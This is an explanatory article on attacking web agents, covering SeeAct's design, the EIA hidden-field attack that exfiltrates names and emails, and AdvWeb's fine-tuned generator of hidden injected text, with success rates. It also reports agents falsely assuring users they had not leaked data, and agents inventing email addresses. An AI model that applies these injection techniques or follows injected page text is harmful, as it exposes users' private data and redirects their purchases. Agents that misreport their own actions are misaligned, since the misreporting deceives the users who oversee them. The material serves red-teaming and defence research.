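# Adversarial attacks on web agents: AdvWeb, environmental injection, and transfer between models and agent frameworks

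## How a web agent turns a page into an action, and who can change the page

A web agent is software that uses a language model to observe web pages and issue browser actions to complete a user's task, such as booking a flight or buying a blanket. The language or vision-language model inside the agent is its backbone. The software around the backbone is the agent framework, which determines what the model receives from each page, how its prompts are divided into stages, and how its answer becomes a click or keystroke.

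An adversarial attack on a web agent alters the page but not the user's request. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) added invisible form fields that collect private data. *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), first published as AdvWeb, trained a language model to write misleading text into a page's code. Other researchers have altered the pixels of a product photo or added a plain pop-up. Researchers usually build such an attack against one agent. Whether it works on another can depend on whether the attacker reuses the finished attack unchanged, reruns the method on the new target, or only changes the old attack's goal.

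All of these attacks must get through the process that turns a page into a browser command, and that process differs from agent to agent.

### One step of a booking

Suppose a user asks a web agent for a flight from Columbus to Los Angeles on 15 May and gives an email address for the ticket. The agent has reached the passenger form, where the email box is still empty. The browser holds the page as a tree of HTML elements, called the Document Object Model (DOM), and renders that tree into the picture a person would see. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what the agent does next into four stages.

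The framework first constructs an observation, which in modern agents is typically a screenshot plus a list of the elements the agent could act on, each with a label such as a number. The backbone receives the observation, the task and the earlier actions, and returns free text. For example, it might remark that the email box is empty, then give a command to type the address into element 21. Code in the framework parses this text, often by matching a fixed pattern, and keeps the command but discards the remark. The framework then finds the element labeled 21, and the browser types the address into it. After the page changes, the loop repeats with a new observation.

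Each label identifies an element in only one rendering of a page. If a list of products comes back in a different order, or a slow-loading advertisement shifts the layout, label 21 may be assigned to a different element. An attack that reliably makes the backbone answer "21" therefore controls the browser only while that label is assigned to the attacker's element. Han and colleagues criticize the designers of earlier image attacks for targeting the model's output without following it through to the browser.

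In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) write each browser action as a triple (e, o, v), where e is the element on the page, o is the operation (click, type or select) and v is the value, which some operations need but a click does not. In the booking, e is the email box, o is "type" and v is the user's email address. Xu and colleagues list the same three parts in a different order.

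### SeeAct's two stages

EIA and AdvWeb both target SeeAct, an agent that Zheng and colleagues built on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used vision-language model. They based its design on the observation that HTML is long and noisy. One page in their paper has 423 elements and would take 186,490 text tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) as HTML, but 1,445 visual tokens as a screenshot. A screenshot does not specify which element the browser should act on, so SeeAct splits each step in two.

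Let i be the screenshot, h the HTML, T the user's task and A the list of earlier actions. A tilde marks a description in words. In the formulation of Liao and colleagues, with each stage as a function computed by the backbone, the step reads:

Action generation: (ẽ, õ, ṽ) = π₁(i, T, A)

Action grounding: (e, o, v) = π₂(i, h, (ẽ, õ, ṽ), T, A)

During action generation, the backbone model receives the screenshot but not the HTML and describes the next action, such as typing the user's email address into the email box. During action grounding, it also receives the HTML and matches the description to one element.

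Simple string parsing recovers the operation and the value well enough. Finding the element is harder, because a phrase like "the email box under the passenger's name" does not by itself identify anything in the code. Zheng and colleagues tried three methods. In the first, the model outputs the element's text and type, and the framework searches the DOM for a match. This fails on the many elements that have no text of their own. In the second, the framework draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model outputs a number, but GPT-4V often gave the wrong number after describing the right element. The third method, textual choices, worked best. A small ranking model selects the 50 most likely elements, the framework presents them as HTML snippets in groups of 17, and the backbone picks one or rejects them all. Zheng and colleagues still report a gap of 20–30% between this method and human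 annotators who read GPT-4V's descriptions and identified the intended element by hand. With those annotators identifying the elements, SeeAct completed 51.1% of its tasks on live websites.

The formulas also show where an attack can enter. The browser renders the screenshot from the HTML, written i = φ(h), where φ is the rendering function. Text in an attribute that the browser never draws, or in a fully transparent element, therefore leaves i essentially unchanged. Such text cannot affect action generation and can only mislead the grounding stage, after the backbone has already described a sensible next action. A visible change reaches both stages. In either case, the backbone can choose an injected element only if the ranking model includes it among the 50 candidates.

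### Other ways of showing a page to a model

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes four page formats: raw HTML, screenshots, the accessibility tree and Set-of-Mark. The accessibility tree is a text outline of a page's elements and labels that browsers produce for screen readers and similar assistive software. In Set-of-Mark, the framework draws a box around every element the agent could use and adds a numbered tag, and the model refers to elements by number. Koh and colleagues prefer numbers to screen coordinates because few models at the time had been trained to point to exact positions.

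*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), developed at the same time as SeeAct, relies on such tags and has no separate grounding stage. A rule-based script draws the numbered boxes, and no ranking model filters the candidates. The backbone model receives the marked screenshot with each element's text, its type and sometimes its aria-label, an attribute that names the element for screen readers and that sighted users don't see. In one call, the model returns a short thought and a command, such as a click on a number. The prompt keeps only the three most recent observations but the full history of thoughts and actions, so a thought shaped by an attack stays in the prompt after the page that caused it has dropped out. WebVoyager completed 59.1% of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, against 40.1% for a version that received only the accessibility tree.

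Later work often classifies agents by how they identify the target of an action. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes browser-use agents from computer-use agents. A browser-use agent receives a screenshot and an indexed list of interactive elements, each with a role and a label, and selects an element by its index. A computer-use agent receives only the screenshot and specifies a position, which in the paper's experiments was a point on a grid running from 0 to 1000.

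If an attacker hides a sentence in the aria-label of the email box, SeeAct can pass it to the backbone only at the grounding stage, while WebVoyager can include it in the same call that decides the action. A browser-use agent receives the sentence only if the framework copies that attribute into the element's label, and a computer-use agent never receives it. An altered photo reaches all four through the screenshot, but the attacker has to make each agent output a different kind of answer: a choice from a list in SeeAct, a tag in WebVoyager, an index in a browser-use agent, or a pair of coordinates in a computer-use agent.

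### The two benchmarks behind most of the attacks

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with snapshots of the pages and the actions a person took, in order, to complete each task. Its step success rate counts a step as successful only if the agent selects both the right element and the right operation on the recorded page.

VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three self-hosted websites (classified ads, a shop and a Reddit-style forum), and every task requires the agent to understand images. The agent acts on a working site, and hand-written checks of its answer or the resulting page determine whether it completed the task.

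Mind2Web's page snapshots do not respond to a wrong click, so experiments on them tend to score single steps, whereas a self-hosted shop can let the agent go on and place the wrong order. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebArena-Pro* that VisualWebArena carries changes over from one task to the next, so an order from one run can contaminate a later one. Their successor benchmark resets every site before each of its 300 tasks and shows pages as an accessibility tree plus a screenshot. The best agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, complete 62.3% of those tasks. The strongest configurations of a generic agent framework reach 30.3%, but they use different backbones, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the framework. The attacks on SeeAct date from the weaker generation of agents available when Koh and colleagues published VisualWebArena,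 when the best agents completed 16.4% of its tasks and people completed 88.7%.

### Who can change the page

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read, rather than in the user's request. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the user typed the malicious prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application feeds retrieved web pages or emails to a language model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and a stranger who controls the data can steer the model. They compared processing untrusted text this way to running arbitrary code. One demonstration used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The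 paper also describes delivering instructions by email, through text that a victim copies and pastes, and inside images.

Liao and colleagues call their variant of prompt injection environmental injection because they fit the malicious content to the page the agent is using, for example by adding a field to a form. Han and colleagues distinguish altered photos from prompt injection because the altered pixels change which element the model selects without containing an instruction for it to follow.

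A site's own developers have the most power to change a page. Liao and colleagues, who propose EIA, and Xu and colleagues, who propose AdvWeb, both assume either a malicious developer or an honest one who has unknowingly used a compromised software library. The EIA attacker doesn't know the user's task or the agent's earlier actions, and so can plan only around what is on the site, such as targeting email addresses where a form has an email field. The attack must also let the agent finish its task, since a failure might alert the user. The AdvWeb attacker works in a black-box setting, with no access to the agent's framework or to the backbone model's weights or output probabilities, and may edit only the HTML, without changing the page's appearance. However, this attacker can test texts on the agent beforehand to learn which ones succeed, then place one at the element the agent will probably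 choose. This requires a working copy of the agent and a good guess at the step it has reached.

The threat is more plausible when the attacker controls only part of someone else's page than when the attacker is the site's developer. A developer who controls the code of a booking form can already record whatever anyone types into it, with or without an agent. Liao and colleagues concede this for individual items such as a name, but argue that the agent also carries the user's whole request, including travel plans and other context that the user never enters on the page and that no ordinary script can read. This gives a malicious developer a reason to target the agent for the whole request, but little reason to do so for individual items. Similarly, a dishonest trading site could falsify an order on its own server without persuading an agent to buy a different stock.

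Advertisers and ordinary users can change part of a page. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues shows a pop-up through an advertisement slot or an injected overlay, and also owns the page that its button opens. The button's destination is in the HTML but not in the screenshot. This attacker knows the website and the user's task. A stronger version also knows how the agent's defence works and can test up to ten versions of the pop-up against it, but cannot see the model's weights. Knowing the task is a strong assumption, because an advertiser on a travel site can guess that a visitor wants a flight, but not much more. Zhang and colleagues also describe two earlier projects with similarly limited attackers: AdInject, which works through advertisements, and WASP, which puts human-written instructions into user content such as Reddit comments.

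A seller who uploads a product thumbnail, or a tutor with a profile photo, controls even less of the page. Han and colleagues study an attacker who controls only one such image. At the time of the attack, this attacker cannot change the site's code, does not know the user's exact request and cannot predict where on the page the image will appear. Before the attack, however, the attacker has the agent's source code and white-box access to its backbone model, meaning the weights and gradients. Han and colleagues present this as a worst case that is realistic for agents running on openly available models. They say the attacker in WebInject, an earlier image attack, also has white-box access and controls the entire rendered page.

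Attacks that require less control over the page thus tend to require more access to the model. An attacker who only needs to change a thumbnail needs the model's weights, while one who doesn't need the weights can often edit the HTML freely. An attack's success rate means little without knowing both what the attacker can change on the page and what access they have to the model.

### What counts as a success

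The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Researchers count quite different events as successes.

Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent's action at one step exactly matches the attacker's target element, operation and value. Liao and colleagues also score a single step, at which the agent must select the injected field and type text with a similarity above 0.95 to the private data the attacker wants. They separately check whether the agent continues normally at the next step. Han and colleagues require the browser to execute the intended action on the attacker's element. They also report a multi-step success rate, which counts runs that end in the corresponding purchase, booking or choice of provider.

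The simplest way to measure a pop-up attack is to count clicks on the pop-up, and Zhang and colleagues note that one earlier study measured only that. They instead measure three stages of the attack. Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page, Engagement means that it attempts some interaction there, and Compromise means that it completes the harmful action by requesting the malicious file, typing something into the fake sign-in form, or granting the permission.

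Two hypothetical runs of the flight booking show how much the rules can differ. In the pop-up run, a notice covers the form and the agent clicks its button, as the attacker intends. The agent lands on a fake sign-in page, types nothing, goes back and books the flight. In the form run, the page contains an extra email field that sends its contents to the attacker, who wants only the address "ana@example.org". The agent types "Ana Ruiz, ana@example.org" into it.

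| Rule | Pop-up run | Form run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action at one step | success | failure |
| Any action on the injected element | success | success |
| Completed harmful outcome | failure | success |

The attack in the pop-up run succeeds if judged by the click but fails if judged by the outcome, because the attacker gets nothing. In the form run, the attacker gets the address, but the attack counts as a failure because the typed text doesn't match the target value. It also fails under the similarity rule. The two strings are 15 and 25 characters long and share 15 characters, so the standard formula, twice the shared length divided by the total length, gives 30/40, or 0.75, which is too low to pass. Single-step rules can therefore overstate harm when an agent recovers and miss it when an agent leaks the data in an unexpected form.

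Zhang and colleagues report 100.0% Diversion, 84.7% Engagement and 89.3% Compromise against a browser-use agent without defences. Damage seems more common than interaction with the attacker's page because the measures cover different runs. Compromise covers all 540 runs, including direct downloads, which don't need such a page. Diversion and Engagement exclude those downloads and cover the remaining 360 runs.

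Agents also make mistakes on pages that nobody has tampered with. On the 177 form-filling steps that Liao and colleagues selected from Mind2Web, SeeAct acted correctly 78% of the time with GPT-4V and 10% of the time with a small open model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. A low attack success rate (ASR) on the small model may show only that it could not fill in forms. Han and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only tasks that the agent completes on the clean page without choosing the attacker's element. Every success is then a change that the attack caused, but the rate covers only tasks the agent can already do, so it is not directly comparable with a rate over all attempted steps.

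## Environmental injection: hidden form fields that collect private data

The Environmental Injection Attack (EIA) adds a field to a web form, labeled as the right place to enter the user's data. The field is invisible to a person looking at the page, but the agent types a name or an email address into it. A script then sends the text to the attacker, and the agent continues its task. Liao and colleagues published the attack at ICLR 2025 and describe their work as the first study of privacy risks to general-purpose web agents on hostile websites.

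The attack targeted either a single piece of personal data or the user's whole request to the agent. With an invisible field, it collected single items in up to 70% of cases but never the whole request. SeeAct divides each step into action generation and action grounding, which explains most of that difference.

### The parts of the attack

Liao and colleagues write EIA as a function that takes a clean page and returns a compromised one:

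h* = E(h, PI, α, β)

Here h is the HTML of the clean page and h* is the HTML after the injection. PI stands for "persuasive instruction", the text that misleads the agent. E is the injection strategy, or the kind of element that carries this text. α is the element's opacity, and β is its position on the page.

To steal a single item, the attacker uses as the PI one short sentence that names a type of data, such as an email address, and presents the field as the place to enter it. The sentence doesn't mention the user's task or tell the agent to ignore anything. It looks harmless on its own because ordinary forms often contain similar guidance.

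There are two injection strategies. In form injection, the attacker adds a new HTML form and puts the persuasive instruction (PI) either in its text or in its aria-label attribute. In mirror injection, the attacker copies the real field, including its styling and naming, and changes the HTML only by adding an attribute that contains the PI. Mirror injection also suits pages that collect data without an HTML form, because the attacker can copy whatever element the page uses.

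Opacity runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully visible), and EIA uses 0 by default. The browser still reserves space for an invisible element, so the injection can leave a blank gap on the page.

Injection positions are labeled relative to the real field, P0. P+1 is directly above it and P−1 is directly below. P+2 and P+3 are one and two levels further up in the page's nested HTML, and P−2 and P−3 are the same distances down. Liao and colleagues also tested the very top and bottom of the page.

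### A recipient's name, step by step

The paper's main example uses GameStop, a video-game retailer. A user asks the agent to buy a $25 digital gift card for Tim Stebee and gives Stebee's email address. The agent has reached the box for the recipient's name, and the attacker has added an invisible field whose PI mentions recipient names.

During action generation, the screenshot doesn't show the injected field, so the backbone describes the correct next action, typing "Tim Stebee" into the recipient-name box.

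The injection reaches the backbone only with the HTML, during action grounding:

(e*, o*, v*) = π₂(i, h*, (ẽ, õ, ṽ), T, A)

Both the real box and the injected field fit the backbone's description, but only the injected field comes with a sentence saying that recipient names belong there. In the example, the backbone cites that sentence as its reason for choosing the injected field.

The attack has changed only one of the action's three parts, the element e. The operation is still "type" and the value is still the correct name. The agent was already about to type the name, so the attacker only had to get it to pick the wrong box and didn't need to persuade it to reveal anything.

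At this point the name is still in the browser, and many forms send data only when someone clicks a button. The attacker would then need the agent to make a second mistake by clicking a button that has no role in its task. EIA avoids this with a script that monitors the injected field. One second after the typing stops, the script sends the text to an outside server and deletes the field. The agent's next observation contains no trace of the injection, its history records that it has entered the name, and it goes on to the email address.

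Liao and colleagues tested whether agents carry on in this way. For each successful attack on GPT-4V, they checked whether the agent's next action matched either what it would have done without the attack or one of the remaining actions in Mind2Web's recording. The next action matched in nearly all cases.

This check covers only one action, so it doesn't test whether the agent can complete the purchase. As the paper describes it, the script deletes the injected field without copying the name into the real one, which stays empty. A live shop would probably reject the form, and the agent would then have to notice the empty field and fill it in. The agent might well do this and complete the purchase without alerting the user, but the experiment can't confirm that.

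### Results by position, strategy and backbone

Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to flag steps in Mind2Web that involve personal data, then checked the labels by hand and removed low-quality cases, which left 177 steps as test cases. They rebuilt the page for each step from its saved snapshot, filled in the results of the earlier actions, and ran a script that inserted the attack. They tested eight positions and three types of injection on SeeAct, with GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA-1.6-Qwen-72B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, as backbones.

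On GPT-4V, the attack success rates were:

| Injection | Top of page | P+3 | P+2 | P+1 | P−1 | P−2 | P−3 | Bottom of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, PI in text | 46% | 42% | 52% | 67% | 66% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| Form, PI in aria-label | 55% | 52% | 58% | 55% | 40% | 40% | 37% | 18% |
| Mirrored field | 44% | 53% | 61% | 70% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 4% |

The highest rate, 70%, came from a mirrored field directly above the real one. The same field reached 25% directly below the real one and 4% at the bottom of the page. Averaged over all backbones and injection types, the rate was 39% directly above the real field, 23% directly below it, 24% at the top of the page and 6% at the bottom. Liao and colleagues suggest that the backbone tends to choose the first suitable element it receives, which favors an injection placed above the real field.

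The differences between injection types fit that explanation. A mirrored field is almost identical to the original, so their order could easily decide which one the backbone picks. Moving the copy from above the original to below it lowered the attack's success rate by 45 percentage points. The same move lowered the rate by one point for a form with the PI in its text, which looks different from the real field in either position.

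Liao and colleagues attribute the top score of mirror injection to how well the copy blends into the page. However, its lead over form injection with text was only three points, or about five of the 177 steps, which is too small to rank the two methods. Averaged over the eight positions, mirror injection had the lowest rate of the three types on every backbone:

| Backbone | Form, PI in text (mean) | Form, PI in aria-label (mean) | Mirrored field (mean) | Best single setting | Correct steps without attack |
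|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 45% | 44% | 38% | 70% | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Qwen-72B | 35% | 22% | 18% | 49% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 11% | 6% | 5% | 16% | 10% |

The means probably understate the threat, because an attacker who controls the page can choose the position. The result from each backbone's best setting probably overstates it a little, because it is the highest of 24.

GPT-4V filled in the right field on 78% of clean pages (last column), so an attack rate of 70% is close to the most an attacker could expect from an agent of that ability. The smallest model filled in the attacker's field more often (16% at most) than the real one (10%). Perhaps the PI made the injected field easier to identify by naming the expected data in plain words. Liao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, although the weaker models also completed far fewer steps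 on clean pages.

For mirrored fields on GPT-4V, the rates were fairly similar across types of website and kinds of personal data.

All of these rates are for injections near the exact field the agent is about to fill. On a real site, an attacker who doesn't know the user's task would have to target one field and wait for an agent to reach it, or add a fake field for every item worth stealing, to get the same placement. Liao and colleagues tested one injection at a time and left pages with several injections to future work.

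### Stealing the whole request

To steal the whole request, Liao and colleagues changed the PI to ask for the agent's task. They found that capital letters and a pretext of verifying identity made the text more effective. But when the injection was invisible, the attack still had a 0% success rate at every position and on all three backbones.

Stealing a name only requires the agent to choose the wrong element, but stealing the request also requires it to type a different value. SeeAct chooses the value during action generation, before the backbone receives the altered HTML. When grounding begins, the backbone has already written that the next step is to type "Tim Stebee", and this description largely determines what it does.

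When Liao and colleagues counted how often the agent chose the injected field, regardless of what it typed, the rate was above zero. The agents entered the ordinary data there. These cases count as failures because the attacker wanted the whole request, but the attacker would still have received a name or an email address.

*Relaxed-EIA* is a version of the attack that can also influence action generation. It uses form injection with the PI in the text and raises the opacity from 0 to 0.2, so that the words appear faintly on the screenshot. If i* is the altered screenshot, action generation becomes:

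(ẽ*, õ*, ṽ*) = π₁(i*, T, A), where i* = φ(h*)

The backbone can now read the PI before it decides what to type. On GPT-4V, Relaxed-EIA obtained the whole request in up to 16% of the 177 steps, or about 28. Both LLaVA models stayed at 0%. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4V's greater ability to read text in images and follow instructions.

Relaxed-EIA worked best at position P−3, and the other positions near the real field gave similar results. This makes sense if the attack depends mainly on the screenshot, where an element's place in the HTML order matters less. Even at P−3, some agents chose the injected field without typing the whole request into it.

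The drawback of Relaxed-EIA is that people can see it. A faint warning in capital letters would look strange on a shop's checkout page, and Liao and colleagues accept that a user watching closely could notice it. They suggest that an attacker might put it at the bottom of the page, where the user may never scroll, but they report consistent success only for positions near the real field.

### What ordinary web attacks can already steal

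Anyone who controls a page's code can record what a visitor types, whether or not an agent is involved. Liao and colleagues mention two ordinary methods: hiding code in the page's JavaScript and adding a script that sends a form's contents elsewhere.

EIA relies on the same kind of script to read the injected field and send the text out. An attacker who can run that script could attach it to the real recipient-name box and collect the name every time an agent entered it, without misleading a model. The 70% result is good evidence that a backbone model can be steered to the wrong element, but it doesn't show that users of web agents would lose data that was safe before.

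Such scripts can't read the user's full request because it exists only in the agent's prompt, so the attacker has to get the agent to type it into a form field. Only Relaxed-EIA did this, with a success rate of at most 16%.

The attacker's gain also depends on the website. An airline's booking form already collects the route, the dates and the passenger's email address, so capturing the user's request would add only details the form doesn't ask for, such as a reason for the trip or a maximum price. The attacker would gain more on a site that needs only one part of a longer request.

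Liao and colleagues also suggest, though they didn't test it, that similar injections could change an agent's behavior, for instance by making it buy the wrong item.

### Limits of the experiments

The experiments used saved pages and began at the step under attack, so the agent didn't have to find the form, deal with error messages or finish the task. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would require measuring the attack throughout complete tasks on working websites.

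The EIA experiments covered only one agent framework, with backbones from 2024 or earlier. According to the EIA paper, the method applies readily to any agent that uses screenshots or HTML. But EIA scored only 4.8–9.6% when Han and colleagues later re-tested it on four agent configurations. They had changed its goal from filling in a form to clicking an element, and had moved the injected text into page content that the agents could see.

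It is also uncertain whether users would notice the attack. A malware scanner and warnings in the agent's prompt did little against EIA in the original tests, but the automatic insertion sometimes visibly changed the page. On the GameStop page, a field at P+2 produced a strip of white space above the recipient-name box.

To show that attackers could avoid such gaps, Liao and colleagues prepared five pages on which the injection was nearly impossible to see. On four of them, they only had to choose a suitable position for the injection. On the GameStop page, they had to adjust the field's size and position manually. SeeAct leaked the data on four of the five pages, so a well-hidden field can work, but five pages are too few to give a reliable success rate.

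People did much better at spotting EIA in a user study for *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on altering small parts of a page's image. The 30 participants chose which screenshot in a pair they thought was malicious, and they picked the EIA screenshot in 58 of 60 votes. An invisible field wouldn't affect the screenshot-based agents that MIRAGE targets, so the participants presumably saw a visible version of EIA. Comparing two screenshots is also easier than noticing a change on a single page during a real task.

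### Later work on environmental injection

Researchers now use the term "environmental injection" for a wider group of attacks. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) applies the term to any attack that reaches an agent through what the agent observes, including uploaded images and short texts, and treats EIA as one example. *MobileProbe* (2026) extends the idea to phone apps. Android isolates apps from one another, which makes hidden HTML fields largely impractical for an outside attacker, so the paper looks for places where an attacker can control content that an app displays.

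*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with EIA, rejects as unrealistic one of EIA's main assumptions, that the attacker controls the whole page. Its attacker can write only where users normally can, such as in forum comments, chat messages and shared files. It also replaces saved pages with working copies of websites connected to a virtual computer, so the agent can carry out the harmful action.

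As in EIA, this attacker doesn't know the user's request and writes text to suit what visitors to that page are likely to want. But most of the attacks instead try to damage or steal files on the user's computer. In tests where the agent had to complete the whole task from the beginning, the attack succeeded in 83% of cases against Claude 4.5 Opus and 50% against Claude 4.6 Opus. These results show that injected text can still cause harm when the attacker has much less control and the agent runs on a live system, but they don't show that hidden form fields work on newer models.

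In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used visible fields instead of hidden ones. They added fields to pages for 39 Mind2Web tasks, asking for private data unrelated to the task, such as a credit score during a flight booking. The agents had a profile containing this kind of data and an instruction to protect the user's privacy.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered the irrelevant data in 77% of cases, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 18–26%. OpenAI's Operator did so in 8%, but it completed only a third of the tasks. Human participants entered the data in 74% of cases, though they may have been less careful because the details belonged to a fictional person. The result is still a reason to doubt that a user watching the agent would stop it.

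In EIA, the user gives the agent only the data the task requires, and the agent types it in the wrong place. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can also reach data the user never meant to share. For example, a user might ask the agent to return a product but leave out a detail that the form requires. The agent can look for it in the user's account, where it may also come across payment records and other people's contact details. The form also has optional fields, with guidance suggesting that extra information would be helpful. The whole form is visible, and it contains no instruction to abandon the task.

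Cheong and colleagues report an average unauthorized disclosure of about 37% across three agent frameworks and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This figure measures how much sensitive material the agent submits in runs where it completes the task, so it is not comparable with EIA's attack success rate.

The results varied widely between models and tasks. On the product-return form, suggestive guidance raised the disclosure score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2.6% to 91.9%, even when its materials included every required detail. Three other models stayed at 0%, though they completed fewer returns. In a job application with a missing email address, three models made up an address. The form rejected the made-up addresses, and the models disclosed nothing sensitive.

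Unlike EIA's theft of single items, GapLeak can give a website data that an ordinary script on the page couldn't collect, because the agent fetches it from elsewhere. This matters most when the data comes from the user's own files, as in the job application and a medical form that Cheong and colleagues also tested. It matters less for the product return, since the retailer already has its customers' order and payment records.

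Agents can also reveal private facts without typing anything. In one scenario in *AgentTell* (2026), Claude opened a help guide for Premium subscribers, and the website's access log recorded the request, which revealed the user's subscription tier. Claude then told the user it hadn't shared the plan's name. Agents gave similar false assurances in 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions in which they leaked information.

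## AdvWeb: training a model to write the injected text

Liao and colleagues wrote EIA's persuasive sentences by hand. Xu, Kang and colleagues automated the writing in *AdvWeb*, which appeared in October 2024, a month after EIA. They trained a small language model to read a page's HTML and produce hidden text that makes the agent enter a value the attacker chose. In their main example, the user asks the agent to add Microsoft stock to a portfolio, and the agent enters NVIDIA instead. The two papers share seven authors.

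Xu and colleagues published the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025 under a new name, AdvAgent. The method still centres on training a model with feedback from a black-box agent. In the final version, they present the work as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and they add to the abstract that defences written into the agent's prompt gave only limited protection.

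### Narrowing the search

An attacker who can edit a page's HTML can do so in many ways, so Xu and colleagues fixed most of the choices in advance. They insert the text directly after the element that the agent should use at that step, in an attribute that the browser doesn't display (aria-label by default). The model writes a placeholder wherever the attacker's value should appear, and the attacker fills it in afterwards.

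The attacker's goal is also narrow. If the correct action is (e, o, v), the attacker wants (e, o, v*), which has the same element and operation but a different value. The agent still types into the stock-symbol box but enters another company's name.

The placeholder lets the attacker change targets without testing on the agent again. To switch from NVIDIA to Apple, the attacker replaces one word in the finished text.

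### Training on successes and failures

Xu and colleagues first gave GPT-4 the HTML of each page and asked for ten candidate texts, sampled at a temperature of 1 to keep them varied. That comes to 2,400 texts for the 240 training tasks. They inserted each text into its page and ran the agent, then labeled the text a success if the agent took the attacker's action and a failure if it didn't.

Some injected texts that misled the agent were almost identical to ones that failed. In one pair of examples, the two texts differ mainly in a pronoun, and in another, by a single added word. Xu and colleagues see this as a reason to learn from the agent's behavior instead of relying on human judgment of what sounds persuasive. Two chosen pairs can't show how often such small changes matter, but the effect of the second training stage, described below, is better evidence for their view.

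The model they trained was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It went through two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the successful texts:

L_SFT(θ) = −E_h Σᵢ log π_θ(qᵢ⁺ | h)

Here h is the HTML of a page, qᵢ⁺ is a text that succeeded on that page, and π_θ(q | h) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to the text q given h. E_h is the average over pages. The loss uses only the successful texts and falls as they become more likely.

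The other stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Xu and colleagues pair each successful text with each failed one:

L_DPO(θ) = −E_h Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(β·r(qᵢ⁺) − β·r(qⱼ⁻))

where r(q) = log [π_θ(q | h) / π_ref(q | h)]

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The log-ratio r(q) is positive if DPO has made a text more likely than it was under that copy, and negative if less likely. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.

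A single pair shows how the loss behaves. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let β be 0.1. Before DPO begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the successful text has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about seven times as likely as before, and the failed text has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. Then:

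0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5

σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62

loss = −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47

If training had gone the wrong way, with −2 for the success and +3 for the failure, the loss would have risen to about 0.97.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of 0 for the successful text and −5 for the failed one would also give a loss of 0.47, although the successful text would be no more likely than before. DPO alone could therefore teach the model to avoid failed texts without making successful ones common. This is one reason to run SFT first, though Xu and colleagues give a different one, that reinforcement learning on its own is unstable.

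The formulas also show that training depends on GPT-4's first guesses. If all ten candidates fail on a page, the page adds nothing to either loss, because there is no success to imitate or to pair with a failure. If all ten succeed, the page contributes to SFT but not to DPO. The method therefore needs a target that GPT-4 can already mislead some of the time. Xu and colleagues also collected all their labels before training began, so the Mistral model was never trained on the agent's reactions to the texts that Mistral wrote. They list this offline feedback as a limitation.

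### Results on SeeAct

Xu and colleagues selected 440 Mind2Web tasks in four domains where a wrong action could have serious consequences, using 240 for training and 200 for testing. They ran SeeAct on either GPT-4V or Gemini 1.5 Flash and trained a separate attack against each. The separate training matters because the texts that worked on GPT-4V succeeded on Gemini in only 18.0% of cases.

| Test | Finance | Medical | Housing | Cooking | Mean |
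|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 100.0% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4V, new target value | 100.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4V, text in the id attribute | 98.0% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4V, text before the element | 26.0% | 82.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 71.0% |

Unlike the first two rows, the last three include only texts that had already succeeded. Xu and colleagues changed one thing about them and measured how often the attack still worked, which is why retargeting can have a higher success rate than the original attack.

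The best evidence that the training works is that the attack succeeded less often without DPO. With SFT alone, it succeeded against GPT-4V in 69.5% of cases, 28 points lower than with both stages. The gap was widest on the cooking sites, where DPO raised the rate from 49.2% to 98.0%. Both versions learned from the same collection of GPT-4 texts, so DPO evidently drew information from the failures that was missing from the successes.

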